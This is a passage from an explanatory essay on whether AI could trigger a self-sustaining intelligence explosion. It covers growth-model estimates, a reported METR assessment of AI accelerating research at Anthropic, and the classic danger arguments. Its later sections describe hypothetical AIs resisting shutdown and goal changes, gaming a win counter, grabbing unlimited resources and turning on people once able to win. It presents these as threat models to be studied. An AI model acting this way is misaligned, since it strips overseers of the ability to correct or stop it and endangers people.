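| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | The same | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 121 months |

If k is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that they never take more than about 46 months in total, however many there are, and the equation predicts infinitely good software at that point. If k is 0.8, software keeps improving forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and the tenth takes 21 months.

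These numbers are illustrative. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between k and b. If k were 0.6 and b were 0.5, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the last and the limit would be about 90 months.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the curve has to flatten somewhere. No program, however clever, will ever make a pocket calculator match a top scientist. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model this limit by subtracting a constant from r each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. They guess that the ceiling is between a million and ten thousand trillion times the efficiency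 of the first AI that can automate AI research, and they call this a massive remaining uncertainty. They base the guess partly on a comparison between AI training and how much a person learns in a lifetime.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a period in which AI did all the research, so estimates of r come from research done by people. When research effort and software have both grown steadily, r is roughly the number of times software doubled for each doubling of effort.

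The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how much each change adds to its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold, but the true value could be above it.

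Epoch AI also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Its middle estimate was above 1 for all four, though none was statistically distinguishable from 1. The data were much thinner here, with only an average rate of improvement over several years for each field, which Epoch AI compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. It trusted the chess result more. The underlying paper, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), is mainly a survey of methods for such estimates and stresses how difficult they are to make.

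Davidson and Houlden, whose work appeared through the research organisation Forethought, built on an earlier paper in which Daniel Eth and Davidson had argued that acceleration was plausible. They started from Epoch AI's figure of about 1.4 for image recognition and adjusted it five times:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes it possible to train a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one.
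- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting.
- They lowered it to 3, because researchers in the past had a growing supply of computing power for experiments, and their scenario keeps it constant.
- They lowered it to 1.7, because some past discoveries were easy ones that became available only when larger computers arrived.
- They lowered it to 1.2, because returns will probably worsen before AI can automate research.

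Davidson and Houlden gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. Their reasons for each adjustment are sensible, but the adjustments are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1. Without the first adjustment, a doubling, the calculation would fall below 1 before the last step. They got the doubling by averaging a factor of 1.7, suggested by small machine-learning experiments, with one of 2.5, suggested by studies of human productivity. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and said they did not put much faith in its specific numbers.

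*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r using data on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from late 2022, and the result is very close to the threshold. Computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, research effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Training efficiency improved at about 1.1 a year, and dividing this by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96.

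Both inputs to that calculation are doubtful. OpenAI's payroll leaves out academics and researchers in other branches of AI, whose ideas language models also use. Ho and Whitfill think academic research effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, which would make the true r higher. They also had to assume a constant rate of software progress, although the arrival of models trained to reason step by step may have sped it up.

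### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the whole hypothesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He takes it to claim that AI systems will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass human intelligence. Accelerating growth rarely lasts long, so he thinks the claim needs very strong evidence, and he finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow, including diminishing returns to research, bottlenecks and physical limits.

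*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, compared research effort with results across the American economy and found diminishing returns. Doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The paper's figures imply an r of about 0.32 for the economy as a whole, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it tried to reproduce this. If AI research resembled the average industry, progress would slow sharply even after AI took over all of the research.

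Defenders can answer that the growth model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through the exponent b, and that r can stay above 1 even so. For chips, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times, so r was close to 5. The history that Thorstad uses against an intelligence explosion therefore includes one case well above the threshold, although the average is well below it. The strength of his objection depends on whether AI software is more like chips or the average. Davidson and Houlden treat most industries as having a lower r than software, and they lowered their estimate in case software became more like those industries.

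Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. If intelligence behaves the same way, each doubling of software quality in the feedback loop would add the same small amount of intelligence. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers much greater intelligence from much better software, but how serious depends on the units used to measure performance. A fixed number of extra chess rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so linear gains in rating make those odds grow exponentially, which is not slow improvement in any ordinary sense. The feedback loop depends on how much research the improved system can do, which chess ratings do not measure.

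The larger the claim, the harder it is to meet his demand for strong evidence. Bostrom's 2014 book treated it as plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. Davidson and Houlden forecast a much slower transition. They give about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' worth. Their forecast is still very uncertain, but it does not require growth to keep accelerating forever.

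### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, which takes computing power. A million automated researchers sharing today's computers would each have very little of it for experiments.

The effect on the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. At one extreme, they are perfect substitutes, and the condition remains r above 1. At the other, every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test. Research effort then stops rising once the computers are fully occupied, and progress slows down whatever the value of r. Economists call two inputs complements when a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. In the case between these extremes, known as Cobb-Douglas, extra thinking always helps, but by less than extra thinking and extra computing together. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research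 output, r falls to a third of its previous value. Ho and Whitfill found that this correction put all their estimates below 1, and it would reduce their 0.96 to about 0.32. (The same correction does not apply directly to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, which already allows for constant computing power.)

Historical data have not shown which case is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used the spending and staffing of leading AI companies to estimate how easily labour could replace computing. Their basic method indicated that labour and computing were substitutes, but the two looked like complements when they allowed for the growing size of the models on which companies must test their ideas. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are good guides to large models.

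Optimists reply that plentiful AI labour would make better use of experiments by choosing them more carefully, catching bugs before they ran and stopping failures early. AI researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecasting project thought they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That is some evidence that computing power is not a hard bottleneck, although the researchers were guessing about conditions they had never worked under and may be wrong. Epoch AI, however, notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, as one would expect if new hardware makes new software ideas possible. It concluded that the evidence for acceleration through software alone was not strong.

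Ho and Whitfill recommend using experiments to settle more of this. A company could randomly assign research teams different computing budgets and compare what they discover, or test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. But the most informative tests would need as much computing power as the largest models, so few organisations could run them.

### More copies or better researchers

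The model also treats twice as many AI researchers as equivalent to researchers who are twice as good. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably change little. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes progress in efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing produces on the tasks AI can already do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

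If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, which limits overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, with less computing power for each. An explosion therefore requires two ratios like r, one for efficiency and one for capability, to both exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. To convert the time horizon into a share of research tasks, Tadepalli had to assume how common very long tasks are in AI research.

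In Tadepalli's simulations, which drew the uncertain inputs at random, an intelligence explosion occurred 49% of the time. The simulations leave out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and either requirement could stop the loop, so the 49% is not quite a forecast. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress had an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

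### Faster progress and explosive progress

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion, though people often treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second. Cunningham and colleagues separate several claims that "recursive self-improvement" can cover. AI may contribute to its own improvement, as iron tools helped make better iron tools. It may become able to do all AI research as well as people can at the same cost. And acceleration may become self-sustaining, so that progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme, where capabilities become infinite in finite time, but most writers, including Tadepalli, also use it for self-sustaining acceleration.

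Full automation could make progress much faster without making it explosive. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This would multiply the thinking available for research by 900, but their middle estimate is that software progress would become only eight times faster, because some work would be duplicated and computing power is limited. The value of r then determines whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down.

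A loop that fails the economists' criterion could still look much like an explosion to people living through it. Suppose r is 0.8 and b is still 1, so the loop must slow down. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months. At eight times that pace, the first doubling takes about 11 days, and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. The doubling time returns to three months after 15 doublings. By then, software is about 33,000 times better, and less than 18 months have passed. At the old pace, software would have doubled six times in that period.

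People could also overlook a self-sustaining feedback loop in AI research, because one that is barely strong enough to sustain itself can begin so gradually that for years it is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. Faster research from one year to the next is not enough to show that such a loop has begun, since computing budgets and staff have been growing too. Cunningham and colleagues try to isolate the feedback by estimating how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research. In their model, acceleration sustains itself only if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they calculated a rise of about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents. They describe this estimate as rough and say that the return has recently been increasing, so the threshold could be reached later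 even if the loop falls short today.

An explosion might also fail to produce superintelligence, because the loop needs only the abilities that make AI research faster, while superintelligence has to cover practically every field. Davidson and Houlden connect the two with a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. On his figures, six years' worth of progress would turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million that were about four times as fast. Each would exceed the top human expert by nearly three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. But the experts in this comparison are technical staff at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues call such capabilities "narrow" and think they could accelerate without the "broad" ones that most of the economy depends on doing so.

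## Measured effects of AI on the speed of AI research

By late 2026, AI was probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models, though by much less than its staff believed. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks studying the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI caused most of the difference. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

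### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and about 15 interviews. It withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

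The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

How fast AI appears to be improving depends heavily on whether one counts models that the public has never used. Three such models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise no change in the pace of progress.

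Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate also varied with the choice of analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may understate how good its models were, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

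METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but that a true factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It limited this estimate to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can mark. Much research is messier, and nobody can write down in advance what a good choice of research direction looks like. If progress on messy work has sped up less, the index overstates how much closer Anthropic has come to automating research.

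METR's staff had thought that a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power. After seeing the internal data, most of those on the project came to believe in the doubling, although some disagreement remained. It is somewhat reassuring that people with no prior commitment to the conclusion found the evidence persuasive.

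### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This does not mean that AI had doubled the speed of research. Call the old pace 1 and the new pace 2. AI then supplies 0.8 of the extra 1, so without it the pace would be 1.2, and AI makes progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. (The calculation ignores whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.)

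The 80% is METR's judgement, based partly on ruling out alternative explanations, the most obvious of which is computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written before the study, linked the recent pace of progress to the growing share of computing power that companies used for reinforcement learning. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share was sizeable, presumably because a small share is much easier to multiply than a large one.

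METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. More chips every year can explain continued improvement in models, but they explain a faster pace only if the supply of chips is growing faster or companies are getting more out of each one. METR's conclusion answers the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't cover the computing power researchers use for experiments, which could also have sped up their work.

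A good idea can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step. Scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as scores for other models. Reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival cannot by itself explain a change a year later. But their arrival shows that progress can speed up this much without AI doing the research. METR accepted that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late 2025 change, and thought that AI's share had grown since.

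Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to indicate which conclusions depended on the missing material.

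McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

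Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the redactions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public had received a verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Publishing that evidence may therefore settle less than critics and believers hope.

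METR's finding about future progress is its weakest. METR saw no evidence that shortages of data, computing power or new algorithms would stop further progress within twelve months. But Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding, and METR warned that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

### Why faster workers do not make research equally faster

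In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the newest internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

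Part of the gap arises because coding is only part of a researcher's work. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for results and discussing them. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

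Research also needs computing power, which does not grow just because people work faster. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where a fixed supply of computing power reduces the gains from extra work without ending them:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of workers)ʷ

Here w is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If computing has a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third, researchers who do their entire job ten times faster make research only 2.2 times as fast. A tenfold speedup in coding alone, which makes the researcher 1.8 times as fast overall, speeds up research by about 22%.

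Nobody knows the right weight, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Speed-up of workers | Research speed-up if w = 0.19 | If w = 0.33 | If w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 12 times | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 40 times | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

The 0.19 is worked out backwards from Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, the estimate implies that people working 40 times as fast would only double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, arguing that they would achieve much more.

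A twelvefold gain for workers is compatible with METR's estimate, since with a weight of one-third it would make research 2.3 times as fast. This can't confirm the twelvefold figure, because a fourfold gain with a weight of one-half fits a doubling just as well.

### Self-reports, code counts and trials

METR has reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

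The slowdown is poor evidence about Anthropic in 2026, because the programmers used tools from early 2025 on large projects they already knew well, and models have become much better since. The gap between how fast the programmers thought they worked with AI and how fast they actually worked is harder to dismiss, because a better model doesn't make its users better at guessing how long they would have taken without it.

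Workers outside Anthropic later reported much smaller gains. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. The median worker thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR doubted even this estimate. Anthropic's staff have better models and are unusually skilled at using them, so one would expect a larger gain there, but perhaps not a twelvefold one.

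In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had also objected that the company's staff survey was too small, that its questions were badly framed and too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was using the survey to argue that its model could *not* automate research, so unreliable self-reports can lead to underestimates of AI's effect as well as overestimates.

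Code output can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged (had accepted into a team's shared program) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

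In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implied. Suppose each piece of code is useful only alongside a fixed amount of other work, such as planning, and an engineer used to divide the day equally between coding and that other work. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could do only twice as much of the other work, and so use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase is inconsistent with these assumptions unless much of the code is wasted or coding used to take up nearly the whole day.

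Kwa considered two other possibilities. AI may have made coding much faster, with engineers now producing a lot of low-value code. Or it may have sped up coding less, but engineers produce more code because the extra code is worth having. In both cases, he estimated that researchers had plausibly become more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only about 26% when labour has a weight of one-third.

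### Why the company's own figures differ

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but less than twofold. METR read a private version that was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the speed-up had already exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

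In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document Anthropic publishes with a new model) put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 later gave about 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it added data from newer models that Anthropic had not released. The figures rose within a couple of months partly because each calculation included different models, so the rise does not show that research sped up by that much.

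The figures also measure different things. Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's doubling is the change in pace from all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of that change, it makes research about 1.7 times as fast, so METR's report that the speed had doubled and Anthropic's denial that AI had doubled it could both be true.

Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for the acceleration of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the report, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". When a company sets a threshold near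 its own best estimate of acceleration, whether it has crossed that threshold can depend on which models, baseline and causes are considered.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. This target is harder to compare because it describes what AI will be able to do by itself. A company could reach it without its rate of progress doubling, or could double its rate of progress long before reaching it. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount.

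### Whether the doubling will sustain itself

If the doubling of the pace happens only once, every two years would bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if it is part of a self-sustaining feedback loop, each two-year period would bring more progress than the last.

One year of data can't distinguish a steady pace of 2 from a pace that climbs from 1.5 to 2.5 over the year, because both produce the same total progress and fit within METR's confidence interval. METR noted that it might be underestimating the acceleration, since some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently risen further.

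Cunningham and colleagues found the feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, but they relied on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which METR's trial gives reason to distrust. This may matter less than it seems, because their estimate depends on the percentage rise in productivity as models improve. If engineers always claim twice their true productivity, that percentage is still correct. Exaggeration distorts the estimate only if its degree changes as models improve, which enthusiasm for each new model could easily cause.

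Better measurements may be hard to get. Two weeks after the Anthropic study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, based on tests of public models. If the loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself, researchers may have to detect it with tests that are already too easy for the newest models.

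## Single-minded goal pursuit as a source of danger

Faster AI research would bring more capable systems sooner, but it does not determine what those systems would do. According to the danger argument, a superintelligence would probably harm people even if its goal sounded harmless, because it would gather resources and remove obstacles to achieve it. The argument is fairly convincing for a machine that pursues one goal without limit and has no serious rivals, but it is much less clear that developers are building such a machine. A theorem about ideal agents supports part of the argument. Evidence from real models is mixed. Larger models state more consistent preferences, but they also fail in scattered ways on long tasks.

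### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. He first used the example to illustrate that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives, since its goal could be arbitrary. He later used it to describe an accident in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine then turns the Earth, and later growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

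The machine would also resist any attempt to change its goal, because it judges every option by the goal it has now. If that goal is X, switching to Y would make X less likely, so the machine would judge the switch to be a mistake. Bostrom drew the hopeful conclusion from the same reasoning that a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly, much as a true friend does not try to become somebody who wants to hurt you.

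Bostrom limited this reasoning to systems with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". It need not apply to people, who have competing drives and ideals and may have no top goal at all. He recommended building superintelligence with an explicit top goal, because a good one would then last. The paperclip maximiser is therefore the kind of machine he favoured, but with the wrong goal. The story may not carry over to language models, whose developers do not write down a top goal for the program to follow.

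He also assumed that the first superintelligence would probably have no rivals and could defeat any attempt to stop it. He still thought developers should build one as soon as they could do it with great care, partly because it could help people survive other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro reached a similar conclusion from a more modest machine. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the example is a robot that wants to win games of chess:

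1. The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. It wins no games while it is off, so it tries to stop people from turning it off.
3. It would stop trying to win if somebody gave it a different goal, so it protects the goal it has.
4. It can play better and for longer with more space, time, energy and matter, so it acquires them without caring who gets hurt.

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that the robot would adopt the subgoal of not being unplugged, even if it felt no fear, because it can't play chess when unplugged. It would also try to improve its own software, since a better algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence.

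The robot's behavior depends heavily on how its designers write the goal. If they tell it to make the number in its win counter as large as possible, it can skip the chess and increase the number directly. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. He also allowed some exceptions to the rule that systems protect their goals. For example, a system might give itself a desire for revenge, even though acting on it would set back its other goals, and let others see this desire to deter attacks.

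Omohundro used an argument from economics to explain why AI systems would pursue goals this consistently. Suppose an agent prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive around in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off by its own standards, and other agents can exploit it. An agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and maximised the average utility it expected. Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would find and remove their own inconsistencies until they behaved this way.

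Consistent preferences do not make an AI system single-minded. An agent that wants a moderate amount of chess, happy neighbours and a working off switch can also have consistent preferences, because consistency restricts only how preferences fit together. Bostrom later doubted that AI systems would even become fully consistent. An agent loses little from beliefs that break the rules of probability if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit them, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

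*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, makes the more basic objection that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined it for. A chess program searches only board positions, which don't include its power cable. This objection works well for Deep Blue, which could not have resisted being unplugged because it had no way to consider the possibility. It is weaker for an agent built on a language model, which can read about its own off switch and take actions on a computer.

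### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the two claims behind these stories more precisely. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final goal. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips as a final goal and steel as an instrumental one.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, so in principle a mind of nearly any ability could have nearly any goal. He meant intelligence in a narrow sense, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. *Arguing orthogonality*, a later defence of the thesis in its published form, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word. (Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon charge that the danger argument mixes this narrow sense of intelligence with another.)

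Bostrom defended the thesis against the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to understand morality and then act on it. Even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully understands them, he argued, a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan very effectively to have all his pain fall on Tuesdays.

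Bostrom allowed a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not be able to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system whose main goal was to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also said that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and that giving a machine a chosen goal might be very hard in practice.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five, with reservations that are easy to overlook:

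| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A program with exact copies may not need any particular one to survive |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with different goals would work for those instead | New goals might win other agents' trust |
| Becoming more intelligent | Better decisions achieve more | The agent may have reliable expert advice already |
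| Better technology | The same materials produce more | Development may cost more than it is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost anything | They may be expensive, or rivals may hold them already |

### Which premise carries the danger

The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone would not guarantee that a superintelligence had good goals. It does not show that bad goals are likely, so it does not predict harm. Instrumental convergence gives more reason for concern, because it connects harmless goals to harmful behaviour. But predicting a catastrophe would take a stronger version of it, since most people want to stay alive and have more money, and very few of them try to take over the world.

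The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) pointed out that the argument also requires the useful means not to be benign, a third thesis that Bostrom's paper leaves implicit. Bostrom came closest to arguing for it when he claimed that an extremely wide range of goals would lead a superintelligence without rivals to seek *unlimited* resources. He argued that once it could build space probes that copy themselves, it would have to give up almost nothing to get more resources, so even a tiny benefit would make them worth having.

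He applied this even to a machine whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, the machine could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the machine would keep checking if using resources had no downside and it had no other goal to pursue. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a small goal is automatically safe, but it requires a machine that values every small gain in certainty. A machine that stopped when it was 99.9% sure, or that was designed to limit its use of resources, would make its paperclips and finish. Defenders can answer that the designers would have to remember to include such a limit and get it right, and that the paperclip story is about mistakes like forgetting one.

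Conflict with people also requires the machine to be strong enough to expect to win. A machine calculating the digits of pi would cooperate with people while that produced more digits, but Bostrom worried that it would turn on them as soon as it expected destroying them to produce more. The presence of other systems of similar power could change its decision considerably, though he admitted that nobody fully understood how.

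### The power-seeking theorem

Examples like these cannot show that *most* goals lead to the same means, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of that claim for a simplified world in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In that world, an agent's actions move it among a finite set of states. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

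An agent can avoid shutdown without placing any value on survival. For example, suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a single end state, where it stays forever, or go right and choose among three end states. It cares only about the reward of the state in which it ends up. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are on the right, so going right is best three times in four. If the left-hand state is shutdown, the agent therefore avoids shutdown three times in four. With a thousand end states on the right, it would do so 1,000 times in 1,001.

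The theorem does not depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the highest reward lands on the left in six of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues proved something similar for much larger worlds. Roughly, if one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another set, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. To prove this, they take each assignment that favours the smaller set and swap that set's rewards with those of its copy in the larger set. The new assignment favours the larger set, and no two assignments turn into the same one.

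They defined the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the rewards in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 0.5 from the single end state. It can expect 0.75 from the best of the three, so going right increases its power. (This 0.75 is an average reward, unlike the probability above.)

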